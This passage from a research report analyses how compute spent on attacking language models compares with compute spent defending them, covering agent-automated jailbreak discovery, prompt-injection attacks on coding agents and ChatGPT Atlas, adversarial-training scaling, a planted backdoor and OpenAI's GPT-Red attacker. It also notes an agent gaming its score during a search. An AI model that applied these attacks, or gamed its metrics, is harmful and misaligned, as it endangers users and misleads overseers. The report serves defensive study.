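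Agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. The loss for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Most of the gains came from combining parts of published attacks and retuning them. The few new ideas mainly helped the search escape when it got stuck. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because the set-up made the agent treat each full attack run as one experiment. On this evidence, though, the agents were much better at using human research than at developing new attacks without it.

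*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to design complete black-box jailbreaking systems over several generations, keeping the best design from each. Its systems succeeded on 96% of test requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the best hand-designed system in the comparison. When the researchers removed the stronger of two starting designs, progress stopped after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer also gave worse results. Finding strong attacks this way apparently depends on good starting designs and a capable designer, and more generations can't fully make up for the lack of either.

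*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested how much freedom an agent needs when it designs attacks. The agent had 30 five-minute cycles to improve a black-box attack program against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The number of cycles was the same in all three versions, so the difference came from what the agent could change.

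### Attacks on coding agents

Attacks on agents can make them delete files or send data to an attacker, as well as produce harmful text. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar research loop against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents used three open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the results don't show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models would resist.

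Before trying an attack, the attacking agent had to state why it expected the attack to work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. One explanation was that the target accepts a claim of ownership without checking it. The system kept an explanation only after at least three confirmations, a high enough share of confirming tests, and at least one successful attack. It ended up with 117 explanations in eight families. The largest family, false claims of authorization, appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent software, model and benchmark.

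The researchers then froze what each method had learned and allowed one attack on each new test case, with no retries. This separates discovery from execution more cleanly than most experiments do. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. Finding the explanations took 594 trial attacks against Claude Code and 634 against Codex, while the competing methods used between 826 and 3,365. Explanations found on one model and used on another had 88% of the success rate of explanations found on the second model itself.

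Some of this lead came from a stronger attacking model. The main system used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most competitors used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate their discovery attacks. When Mao and colleagues ran their system with Qwen-3.7-Max against DeepSeek, it tied the best of four competitors on one benchmark, led by about 11 points on another and led by only one point on the third. The public attacks that came with the third benchmark did slightly better than the full system, so automated discovery did not always improve on existing attacks.

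A high success rate during discovery was a poor predictor of success on new cases. The system included a critic that looked for gaps and misleading successes every ten experiments. Without it, success during discovery in one setting fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by 17.8 points.

Defenders can use the same explanations. The researchers wrote patches that targeted the conditions behind each family, such as a missing authorization check, and average attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 points. But they tested the patches on existing attacks and did not restart the search against the patched agents, so new attacks designed around the patches might reverse some of that drop.

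### What more discovery compute buys

None of these studies measures how attack quality scales with discovery compute. Measuring this would require running several independent searches at each of several discovery budgets, then testing all the resulting attacks at the same execution budget. The studies track progress within one or two long searches or compare different systems with similar budgets. A single search can look successful because of one lucky idea, and its later experiments build on the earlier ones.

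In *Claudini*'s random-token run, the 67 experiments after the 15th version made the method much better on the development targets but hardly any better on new ones. The loss on the model used for development was 5.24 for the first version, 0.54 for the 15th and 0.12 for the 82nd. On new targets, averaged over five models, the loss was 1.88 for the 15th version and 1.85 for the 82nd. In one run against the safeguard model, the agent started to game its score after about 95 experiments, for instance by searching for lucky random starting points. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did not get better on new requests.

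Gautam and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Against four moderately protected models, their agent found 579 jailbreaks at a nearly constant rate, for a total of $41. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, OpenAI models with stronger safeguards, its starting techniques stalled at 1–2% success. The agent then invented two new techniques, which produced 97% of the 258 jailbreaks it found against these models, for a total of $75. Each jailbreak cost about 29 cents, compared with 7 cents for the moderately protected models. A developer who stopped the search during the long unproductive phase would have overestimated the models' safety. Discovery may come in jumps, so a smooth curve fitted to the early results could be misleading.

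Searches can also become repetitive. Yuan and colleagues found the same few techniques in nearly every generation of one search, probably because the designer had learned them from published research. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AutoPI* that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against one defender. Spending more on a search with this problem mostly produces variations on known attacks.

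*AutoPI* includes one of the few comparisons that count the compute used to discover attacks. Damianakis and Psounis gave each prompt-injection system the same total compute, so a system that had trained its attacker beforehand could make fewer attempts. With training included, their own system, which needs none, used 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, while three others used between 2.9 and 14.5. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning still had the highest success rate against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on the main benchmark. At that budget, training helped more than extra attempts, partly because the training compute was spread over the benchmark's 949 test cases. An attacker with only a few targets might do better without training.

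Discovering attacks in *Claudini* also took little compute compared with executing them. A run of 100 experiments on the safeguard model, each limited to 10^15 FLOPs, would take about 10^17 FLOPs, a third of the budget for a single attack in the final test. Repeating experiments with different random seeds would raise that figure. For the random-token run, 100 experiments on five targets at 10^17 FLOPs each would take 5 × 10^19 FLOPs, the same compute as 50 attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B. These estimates leave out the compute the agent used to read results and write code, for which *Claudini* gives only subscription prices of $20 to $200. Without a figure for the agent's compute, nobody can calculate a full offense-defense slope for this kind of attacker.

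### From open weights to closed models

*Claudini*'s methods need gradients, so outsiders cannot run them on closed models. An attacker could develop a string on an open model and try it on a closed one, but the results above don't cover that. They show that an agent can improve white-box attacks, including attacks on a model with adversarial training, but they provide little direct evidence about commercial services.

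The black-box systems are more relevant to closed models, and their results vary widely. Gautam and colleagues' best set of 200 prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, which the agent had practiced on, and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which it had not. Yuan and colleagues reported success rates of 88% on GPT-5.2, 100% on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5, using systems designed against small open models.

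Much of the difference is probably due to the compute used to execute the attacks. Gautam and colleagues sent finished prompts to the target without adapting them, while Yuan and colleagues' systems could keep querying the target and revising their attacks. The tests also used different requests and judges, and Gautam and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if two of three judge models agreed. Prompts that had already succeeded worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4. An attack may therefore need many attempts each time it is used, so executing it still takes compute after it has been discovered.

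If Yuan and colleagues' systems still used the small attacker models they were designed with, their results also fit poorly with the capability-gap curve, which predicts a low success rate for a weak attacker against a much stronger target. A well-designed system may compensate for a weak model, just as a better method shifted the curve in Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues' experiments.

Developers have one clear advantage because they can run white-box searches on their own closed models before release and find weaknesses that outsiders without the weights would struggle to find. *Claudini* recommends that any new defense at least withstand attacks developed by AI agents. But developers still have to fix each weakness they find, then start the search again on the repaired model.

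## What happens when both sides double their compute

Adversarial training repeats this cycle of search and repair. Its value to a developer depends on how much more compute the next attack needs after each round. Howe and colleagues measured this increase on models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the models were classifiers, which choose between two labels, so there is no doubt about whether an attack worked. The researchers took ten models from Pythia, an open family built for research, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that picks a label. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so size is the main difference between them. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

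In six classification tasks, the models had to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, choose the more helpful of two assistant replies, choose the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords matched, and pick the longer of two words. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one, or a refusal into an answer. Examples that a model got wrong without an attack did not count.

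Each attack adds a short string to the text. RandomToken draws ten random tokens and keeps redrawing until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. GCG improves ten tokens over many steps. It was run separately on every example, which makes the attack strong. BEAST, which needs no gradients, builds a 25-token string one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions as it goes.

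### Size alone is an unreliable defense

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attack better on some tasks and no better on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. The chat models became harder to break with each increase in size, but they had already been through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the regular pattern.

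Earlier work on chat models is just as mixed. Canale reviews three studies. In one, larger safety-trained models were harder to red-team. In another, model size had no relation to jailbreak success between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the third, larger models could be jailbroken with fewer examples of bad behavior in the prompt.

The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. On each model, the odds of success roughly followed a power law:

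success rate / (1 − success rate) = B × C^a

Here C is the attack compute, and B and a are constants for that model. While successes are rare, doubling the compute multiplies the success rate by about 2^a, so the attacker gains less from each doubling when a is lower. Howe and colleagues estimated how much a changes when a model becomes ten times larger. The table gives their estimates and, in parentheses, the share of the variation in a that model size explains.

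| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 (78%) | – | – | – |
| More helpful reply | −0.33 (80%) | – | – | – |
| More harmless reply | −0.24 (18%) | −0.09 (6%) | +0.11 (4%) | −0.24 (47%) |
| Spam | −0.08 (9%) | +0.14 (25%) | −0.46 (33%) | +0.25 (32%) |
| Password match | −0.02 (0%) | – | – | – |
| Word length | +0.07 (2%) | – | – | – |

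Only the first two rows show a clear benefit from size. On spam, whether size helps or hurts depends on the attack in both model families, and the Qwen2.5 estimates use only four or five models each. A developer could not count on a bigger model to slow down an attacker who can choose between methods.

### What adversarial training buys

Each run of adversarial training began with a classifier that had already learned its task. In each round, the researchers ran GCG on 200 examples and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool of past attacks. The sampling favored recent attacks and attacks that worked well. They saved a copy of the model after every round.

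The training attacks grew from about 8 GCG steps at the start to 64 in the last round. The researchers then tested the saved copies of the model on 500 other examples with attacks of up to 128 steps, twice as long as the longest attack in training.

On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute initially succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. More rounds of adversarial training brought the success rate below 5% for every model size, and accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

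Making a model bigger takes far more compute than adversarial training to get the same protection. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, an earlier version of the study, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training to cut attack success on film reviews from 95% to 2% with less than 2% of pretraining compute. Scaling up an undefended model only cut attack success to 15%, and size helped more on film reviews than on any other task tested.

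Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. The training schedule may account for part of the saving in rounds. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, so that every size used a similar amount of compute. At every size, the attacks lengthened from 8 to 64 steps over the course of training. By the fifth round, the largest models were training against 64-step attacks, while the smallest were training against attacks of about 13 steps. The larger models may have learned more per round because they had harder examples.

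Adversarial training improved models of all sizes at similar rates. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not widen it.

### When the attacker changes method

Developers rarely know which attack a model will face, so Howe and colleagues trained models on one attack and tested them on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | All sizes kept their robustness |
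| GCG | BEAST | All sizes became much more robust |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stalled |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size became reliably robust |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models gained something, large ones less |

The third and fourth rows are the most worrying for a developer. Both use the same attack algorithm and change only the position of the string. Moving the string slightly defeated the training on small models, and moving it to the front defeated it on every model. Larger models coped with a larger change, so an even larger model might learn to handle strings at the front too, but these experiments contain no sign of it.

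Training on RandomToken failed for a different reason. Some models had up to 250 rounds of it, with as many as 2,048 random strings per example, so too little training was not the cause. The training cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. In Canale's reanalysis of the same data, GCG's success rate never fell to 10% against any saved copy of a model, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Random draws very rarely produce the strings that a gradient search finds, so the model almost never trains on them. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models improved by learning a simple rule, to discount nonsense at the end of a text, but an attacker who can use the model's gradients can find nonsense that still works.

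Canale's own experiment on chat models gave a similar result. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size. When the training left out the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, at four of the five sizes. The backdoor was probably more persistent because it sat in a frozen add-on that the training could counteract but not edit.

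### The attacker's gain from a joint doubling

Howe and colleagues plotted one line for each model. The horizontal axis shows the compute used so far on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the GCG compute needed to reach a 2% success rate, both on logarithmic scales. On the spam task, the lines cover nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Every line rises, so more training always increases the compute the attack needs, but the slopes are all below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

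The paper gives no numerical values for these slopes, but the attacker's advantage depends heavily on them. After ten joint doublings, the attacker would have twice the compute needed to hold the success rate steady if the slope were 0.9, and 128 times as much as needed if it were 0.3. In the 2024 version, which used a 5% success rate, the researchers described the balance as roughly equal for some tasks and model sizes and favorable to the attacker for others, so at least some of the slopes may be close to 1.

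The slopes were lower when the attack differed from the one used in training, as when the attacker used BEAST or moved the string. Extra training still increased the compute these attacks needed, but by less than it did for the attack used in training. An attacker can therefore benefit both from the joint doubling and from choosing a method that the developer did not train against.

A 2% success rate probably makes the attacker's position look better than a higher target would, because it only requires breaking the easiest 2% of examples. On spam, the researchers noticed that adversarial training also reduced the attacker's return on further compute, which is the exponent a in the formula above. If a falls as training continues, the compute needed for a 50% success rate rises faster than the compute needed for 2%, so the slope at 50% is higher. A developer who only cares about stopping most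 attacks may therefore be in a better position than the published lines suggest.

All of these lines come from classifiers. The researchers attacked chat models but did not adversarially train them, so they did not measure a slope for a model that must refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The results apply more directly to the classifiers that some companies use to screen messages than to chat models.

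### One attack against a whole course of training

On the spam chart, the attacks use roughly 10^−8 to 10^−6 of pretraining compute per email, and the whole course of training uses roughly 10^−4 to 10^−2. In the middle of those ranges, the developer has used about as much compute as 10,000 attacks. At a 2% success rate, 10,000 attacks on different emails would produce about 200 successes, so a spammer who wants more than that would have to use more compute than the developer did.

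Most of the developer's compute goes to running attacks, which helps explain the gap. A GCG step runs the model on 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which takes about 262 FLOPs per parameter for each token of text. Training on an example takes about 6. In a round with 64-step attacks, the search uses 200 × 64 × 262, or about 3.4 million FLOPs per parameter and token of text, while the training uses 1,000 × 6, or 6,000. Even with 8-step attacks, the search takes more than 98% of the round's compute, although software that reuses calculations for the unchanged part of the text would lower that share somewhat. The ratio of defense to attack compute is therefore roughly the number of attacks the developer had to run before the model became robust.

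### Defense compute on larger models

Canale's reanalysis found that this requirement grows as model size to the power 0.60. It covers eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each on the spam task. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which prevents an analyst from choosing the version of the analysis that gives the most striking answer.

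A model reached the target when 128-step GCG succeeded on at most 10% of examples, both for that copy of the model and for the next one tested, and accuracy on ordinary emails stayed within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target. The smallest model needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOPs, and the largest needed 1.4 × 10^18, or about an hour on one data-center accelerator. The largest model is about 350 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much defense compute, so defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

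The exponent was below 1 on the other three tasks too.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

Changing the details of the spam analysis made little difference. A 5% target gave 0.58 and a 20% target gave 0.47. Testing with shorter attacks gave 0.50. Leaving out one model size at a time gave values between 0.55 and 0.66, so the result doesn't depend on any single model size.

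The training schedule is a bigger concern. Canale suspects that it inflated the compute requirement for small models, which spent many rounds on short attacks before they trained on long ones. If so, the small models would have needed less compute under a better schedule, and the true exponent would be higher than 0.60. The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their exponent was 0.25, lower than the main estimate, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to settle whether the true exponent is above 0.60. The data also don't establish whether the exponent would stay below 1 if every model had the same schedule.

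### How both results can be true

Canale's result is consistent with slopes below 1, because each slope describes training one model further, while Canale's exponent describes moving to a larger model.

The compute for a 128-step attack grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, while the defense compute grows as N^0.60. Across models of increasing size, attack compute therefore grows as defense compute to the power 1/0.60, or about 1.7. Canale's interval for the 0.60 exponent puts that power between 1.3 and 2.4. So a line through one point from each model has a slope above 1, even though each individual model's line has a slope below 1.

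Much of the defender's gain comes from the extra compute an attacker needs to run a larger model. Suppose every model's own slope is 0.5, and compare two models that have had the same number of FLOPs of adversarial training, one ten times larger than the other. Canale's exponent then implies that an attack on the larger model would succeed in half as many steps. But each step would take ten times as much compute, so the whole attack would take five times as much.

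### How far the trend would have to continue

Canale's exponent allows a rough estimate of when attack might become more expensive than defense, as Howe and colleagues suggest it eventually could.

For a 200-token email, a 128-step GCG attack takes about 6.7 million FLOPs per parameter. Pretraining a Pythia model takes 1.8 trillion per parameter, so the attack uses about 4 millionths of pretraining compute. The developer's defense uses about 800 times as much compute as the attack on the smallest model and about 80 times as much on the 2.6-billion-parameter model, where it takes 0.03% of pretraining compute. The gap therefore narrows as models grow. If it keeps narrowing at the same rate, N^0.40, a single attack would take as much compute as the whole defense on a model about 60,000 times larger, with around 150 trillion parameters. The model would have to be about 2,000 times larger at the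 favorable end of Canale's interval and about 450 million times larger at the unfavorable end.

Counting successes instead of attempts brings the crossover much closer. At the 10% target, only one attack in ten succeeds, so each success takes about ten attacks' worth of compute. This reduces the gap on the 2.6-billion-parameter model from a factor of about 80 to about 8. At the central estimate, that gap would close on a model about 180 times larger, with around 500 billion parameters, which is a realistic size for a modern model. At that size, an attacker who wanted a thousand successes would still need a thousand times as much compute as the developer, but one who reused a single universal attack might need very little.

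The training procedure would also have to change. Each round attacks 200 examples, and the first round of the five-round schedule uses about 19 steps on each. That round therefore takes about as much compute as thirty 128-step attacks, whatever the model's size. For one attack to take more compute than that, either the model would have to withstand nearly 4,000 GCG steps after a single round of training on 19-step attacks, or far fewer than 200 examples would have to be enough for the developer. Larger models need fewer examples, by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in size, but a round must still include at least one attack.

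A trend fitted to small models may also underestimate how fast defense compute grows at larger sizes. Canale proves that it does if defense compute is the sum of what several weaknesses require and each part grows with model size at its own rate, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. For example, one weakness might account for 1% of the defense compute and grow as N^1.2 while the remaining 99% grows as N^0.5. Once the model is about 700 times larger, the two parts are equal, and the total soon starts to grow faster than pretraining compute. In the spam data, the exponent seemed to rise with size, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

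Finally, the estimate assumes that the attacker keeps using GCG and that the developer keeps training against it. A better attack would reduce the compute the attacker needs on every model. At the central estimate, an algorithm that halved the compute per success would make the crossover model between five and six times larger. An unfamiliar attack would also put the developer on one of the lower slopes that Howe and colleagues found. In the 2024 paper, they concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve the problem even at larger scales. In the 2025 version, they were more hopeful about large models, but that hope depends on a trend continuing well beyond the sizes they tested.

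### Cheaper attacks for training

Nearly all of the defense compute goes into finding attacks, so a search that uses less compute would help the developer most. Howe and colleagues point to latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. Unlike tokens, the numbers in that representation can change by small amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly without testing replacements. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, or about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, which is about 44 times less than the 262 for GCG.

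The defender gets most of the saving, because someone attacking a commercial service does not have the weights. But an internal change may not correspond to any text an attacker could write, so some of the training may go toward resisting attacks that nobody can carry out. The model may also learn to resist some attacks that GCG would have missed, such as strings in unfamiliar positions. The benefit therefore depends on how much training on each internal attack improves robustness to real text, which cannot be inferred from the saving per step.

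Howe and colleagues think that latent methods might change the slopes in the defender's favor. A fixed saving would not be enough to do so. If latent training gave the same robustness for a forty-fourth of the compute at every level, the relation between the two sides would become

A = c(44D)^s

which has the same exponent as before. At s = 0.5, the attacker would need about 6.6 times as much compute as it does now for any given amount of training. That is a real gain, but the attacker would recover it after five or six joint doublings. To raise the slope, latent attacks would have to save proportionally more as training went on, for example by continuing to find new weaknesses after GCG has started to need many more steps for each success.

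## Automating defense by training against an AI attacker

A developer can also reduce the compute needed for the search by training a language model to write the attacks. A 128-step GCG attack on a 200-token text takes about 6.7 million FLOPs per parameter of the target, and each new text needs a new search. If the attacker model is as large as the target, and writing and testing an attack takes 2,000 tokens, each attempt takes about 4,000 FLOPs per parameter. Many attempts will fail, and the developer has to train the attacker first, but it can spread the training compute over millions of attacks.

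### The training loop for ChatGPT Atlas

By December 2025, OpenAI was using such an attacker to protect ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

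The attacker tested its attacks in a simulation and studied how the target responded, as SC Media reported. It could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox, and an agent that was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO.

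OpenAI then trained updated agents against the attacker. In a statement to users quoted by ITPro, it said it prioritized attacks that the current agents failed to resist. This saves compute, because a model learns little from attacks it already resists. Even with this training, the company considered prompt injection, like scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

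In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* described a much more ambitious attacker. GPT-Red learned through self-play, competing against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time.

GPT-Red and the defenders trained in simulated tasks where a prompt injection might appear. Each simulation specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure. A defender earned one when it resisted the attack and completed its original task, so it could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger or more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

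Variety among the defenders matters because an attacker that faces only one can settle on a few tricks that happen to work against it. A defender that faces only the newest attacks can also forget how to resist older ones, and training may then repeat the same cycle of attacks and defenses.

In game-theory terms, the developer wants the defender d that minimizes

max over attackers a of S(a, d)

where S is the attack success rate. If training found this minimum, no attacker in the game could do better against the finished defender. But the guarantee would cover only the attacks and situations that the game includes. Reinforcement learning also may not find the best attacker, so a low success rate can mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker has stopped improving.

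OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. In the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker precursors in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house and, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), refuses to release the model.

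### How good an attacker it is

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition. OpenAI used a copy of its test environments to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers in attacking GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not seen the scenarios or the attack goals in training. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%.

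The comparison shows that GPT-Red can attack in unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-Red compares with a determined expert, because OpenAI's announcement omits how long the people worked on each scenario and how many attempts each side made. An attacker that can make thousands of attempts would find more attacks than a person even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

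In a second test, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 prompted to act as an attacker, to separate the effect of specialized training from general ability. Each model tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens, so its training had improved its attacks as well as its persistence. It also transferred an attack from a simulation to a live agent that ran a vending machine.

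### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attacks that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", after the reasoning that models write out before they answer. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. GPT-Red's direct injections overall succeeded against Sol only 0.05% of the time.

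In a direct injection, the user types an instruction that tries to override rules set by the company that built the application. In an indirect injection, which is what most people mean by prompt injection, the instruction comes from a web page, an email or a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest of the three. Sol's failure rate was therefore about 75 times as high for indirect injections as for direct ones, and its greater capability gave it no advantage over the cheaper models.

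If every attempt against Sol had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The true figure is probably lower because the scenarios differ in difficulty.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of known injections that successive models resisted in connectors (links to outside apps) and in search and function calls.

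| Where the injection appears | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Almost all the progress on connectors came with GPT-5.2, before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's precursors to train production models. Most of the progress on search and function calls came later, so GPT-Red is a more plausible cause of that progress. But each release also differs from the last in many other ways, so a cleaner test would compare two versions of GPT-5.6, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without.

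OpenAI reports that the extra robustness did not reduce GPT-5.6's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

### Resistance to other attackers

The 0.05% result comes from simulations that GPT-5.6 had not seen, but the attacker was GPT-Red, which had also produced the attacks GPT-5.6 was trained on. GPT-Red had finished training by then, so it could not learn new attacks against the improved model. A harder test would freeze GPT-5.6, train a new attacker against it and measure how much compute that attacker needs to succeed.

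Jailbreak results suggest that the protection was narrow. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, without its outside safeguards, against attackers that adapt over a long conversation. It found Sol about as resistant as GPT-5.5, even though Sol was far better at resisting injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows the same pattern for an updated version released in August.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives better evidence that adversarial training can carry over to a new attacker. OpenAI trained Astra against both jailbreaks and injections, then tested it on fixed jailbreak prompts written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

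The card gives only the combined refusal rate. If Astra refused 97.3% of all prompts, it refused at least 94.6% of the unfamiliar half, even if every failure was in that half.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused | Lowest possible rate for Astra on the unfamiliar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
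| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

The table exaggerates the difference between the two models. The attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and nobody had adapted the prompts to Astra. Still, refusing at least 83% of prompts from an unfamiliar attacker is a real gain. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt during a conversation. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

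The measured improvement against indirect injections depends heavily on the attacker. GPT-Red's success rate was 3.77% against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition, tested both models on 1,810 selected attacks from its contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If all attempts are equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a 3.5-fold drop. Astra had additional safeguards switched on in Gray Swan's test, so the drop from training alone may have been smaller.

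The offense-defense slope also depends on these ratios. If every attempt takes the same compute, GPT-Red needed about 18 times as much compute per success against Astra as against Sol. The slope between the two models would then be above 1 if OpenAI used less than 18 times as much defense compute on Astra as on Sol, and below 1 if it used more. With Gray Swan's attacks, the threshold is about 3.5 times. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red gives no compute in FLOPs, so it doesn't show whether the slope is above or below 1 in either case. Even with those figures, the slope would be a rough estimate, because Sol and Astra differ in much more than their adversarial training.

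Astra's greater caution probably made it refuse more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested both models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. In OpenAI's own broader tests, Astra was both safer and less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests, so the extra refusals may be concentrated in biology.

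### Will the attacker keep improving?

Wallace expects a "self-improvement flywheel", in which each more robust GPT model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. An attacker can learn more from training against a robust model than against one that simple attacks can break.

But reinforcement learning also requires that some attacks succeed. If the attacker's success rate falls from 10% to 0.05%, it needs an average of 2,000 attempts per success instead of ten, which takes 200 times as much compute. As successes become rarer, finding new attacks for training takes more and more compute, so the training loop will work only if each new attacker improves enough to compensate. The developer can ease the problem by starting with weaker defenders or easier scenarios, or by rewarding partial progress.

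### 700,000 GPU-hours of jailbreak search

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. The search combined optimization, reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of attack, and it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. An A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, so the search used about 7.9 × 10^23 FLOPs at peak speed, or about 3 × 10^23 at a more realistic 40% of peak.

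That is roughly the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The same compute would run about 300,000 of *Claudini*'s most compute-intensive attacks, at 10^18 FLOPs each. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier for an H100, the search would cost around $440,000. It would be large by the standards of published jailbreak research, but a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

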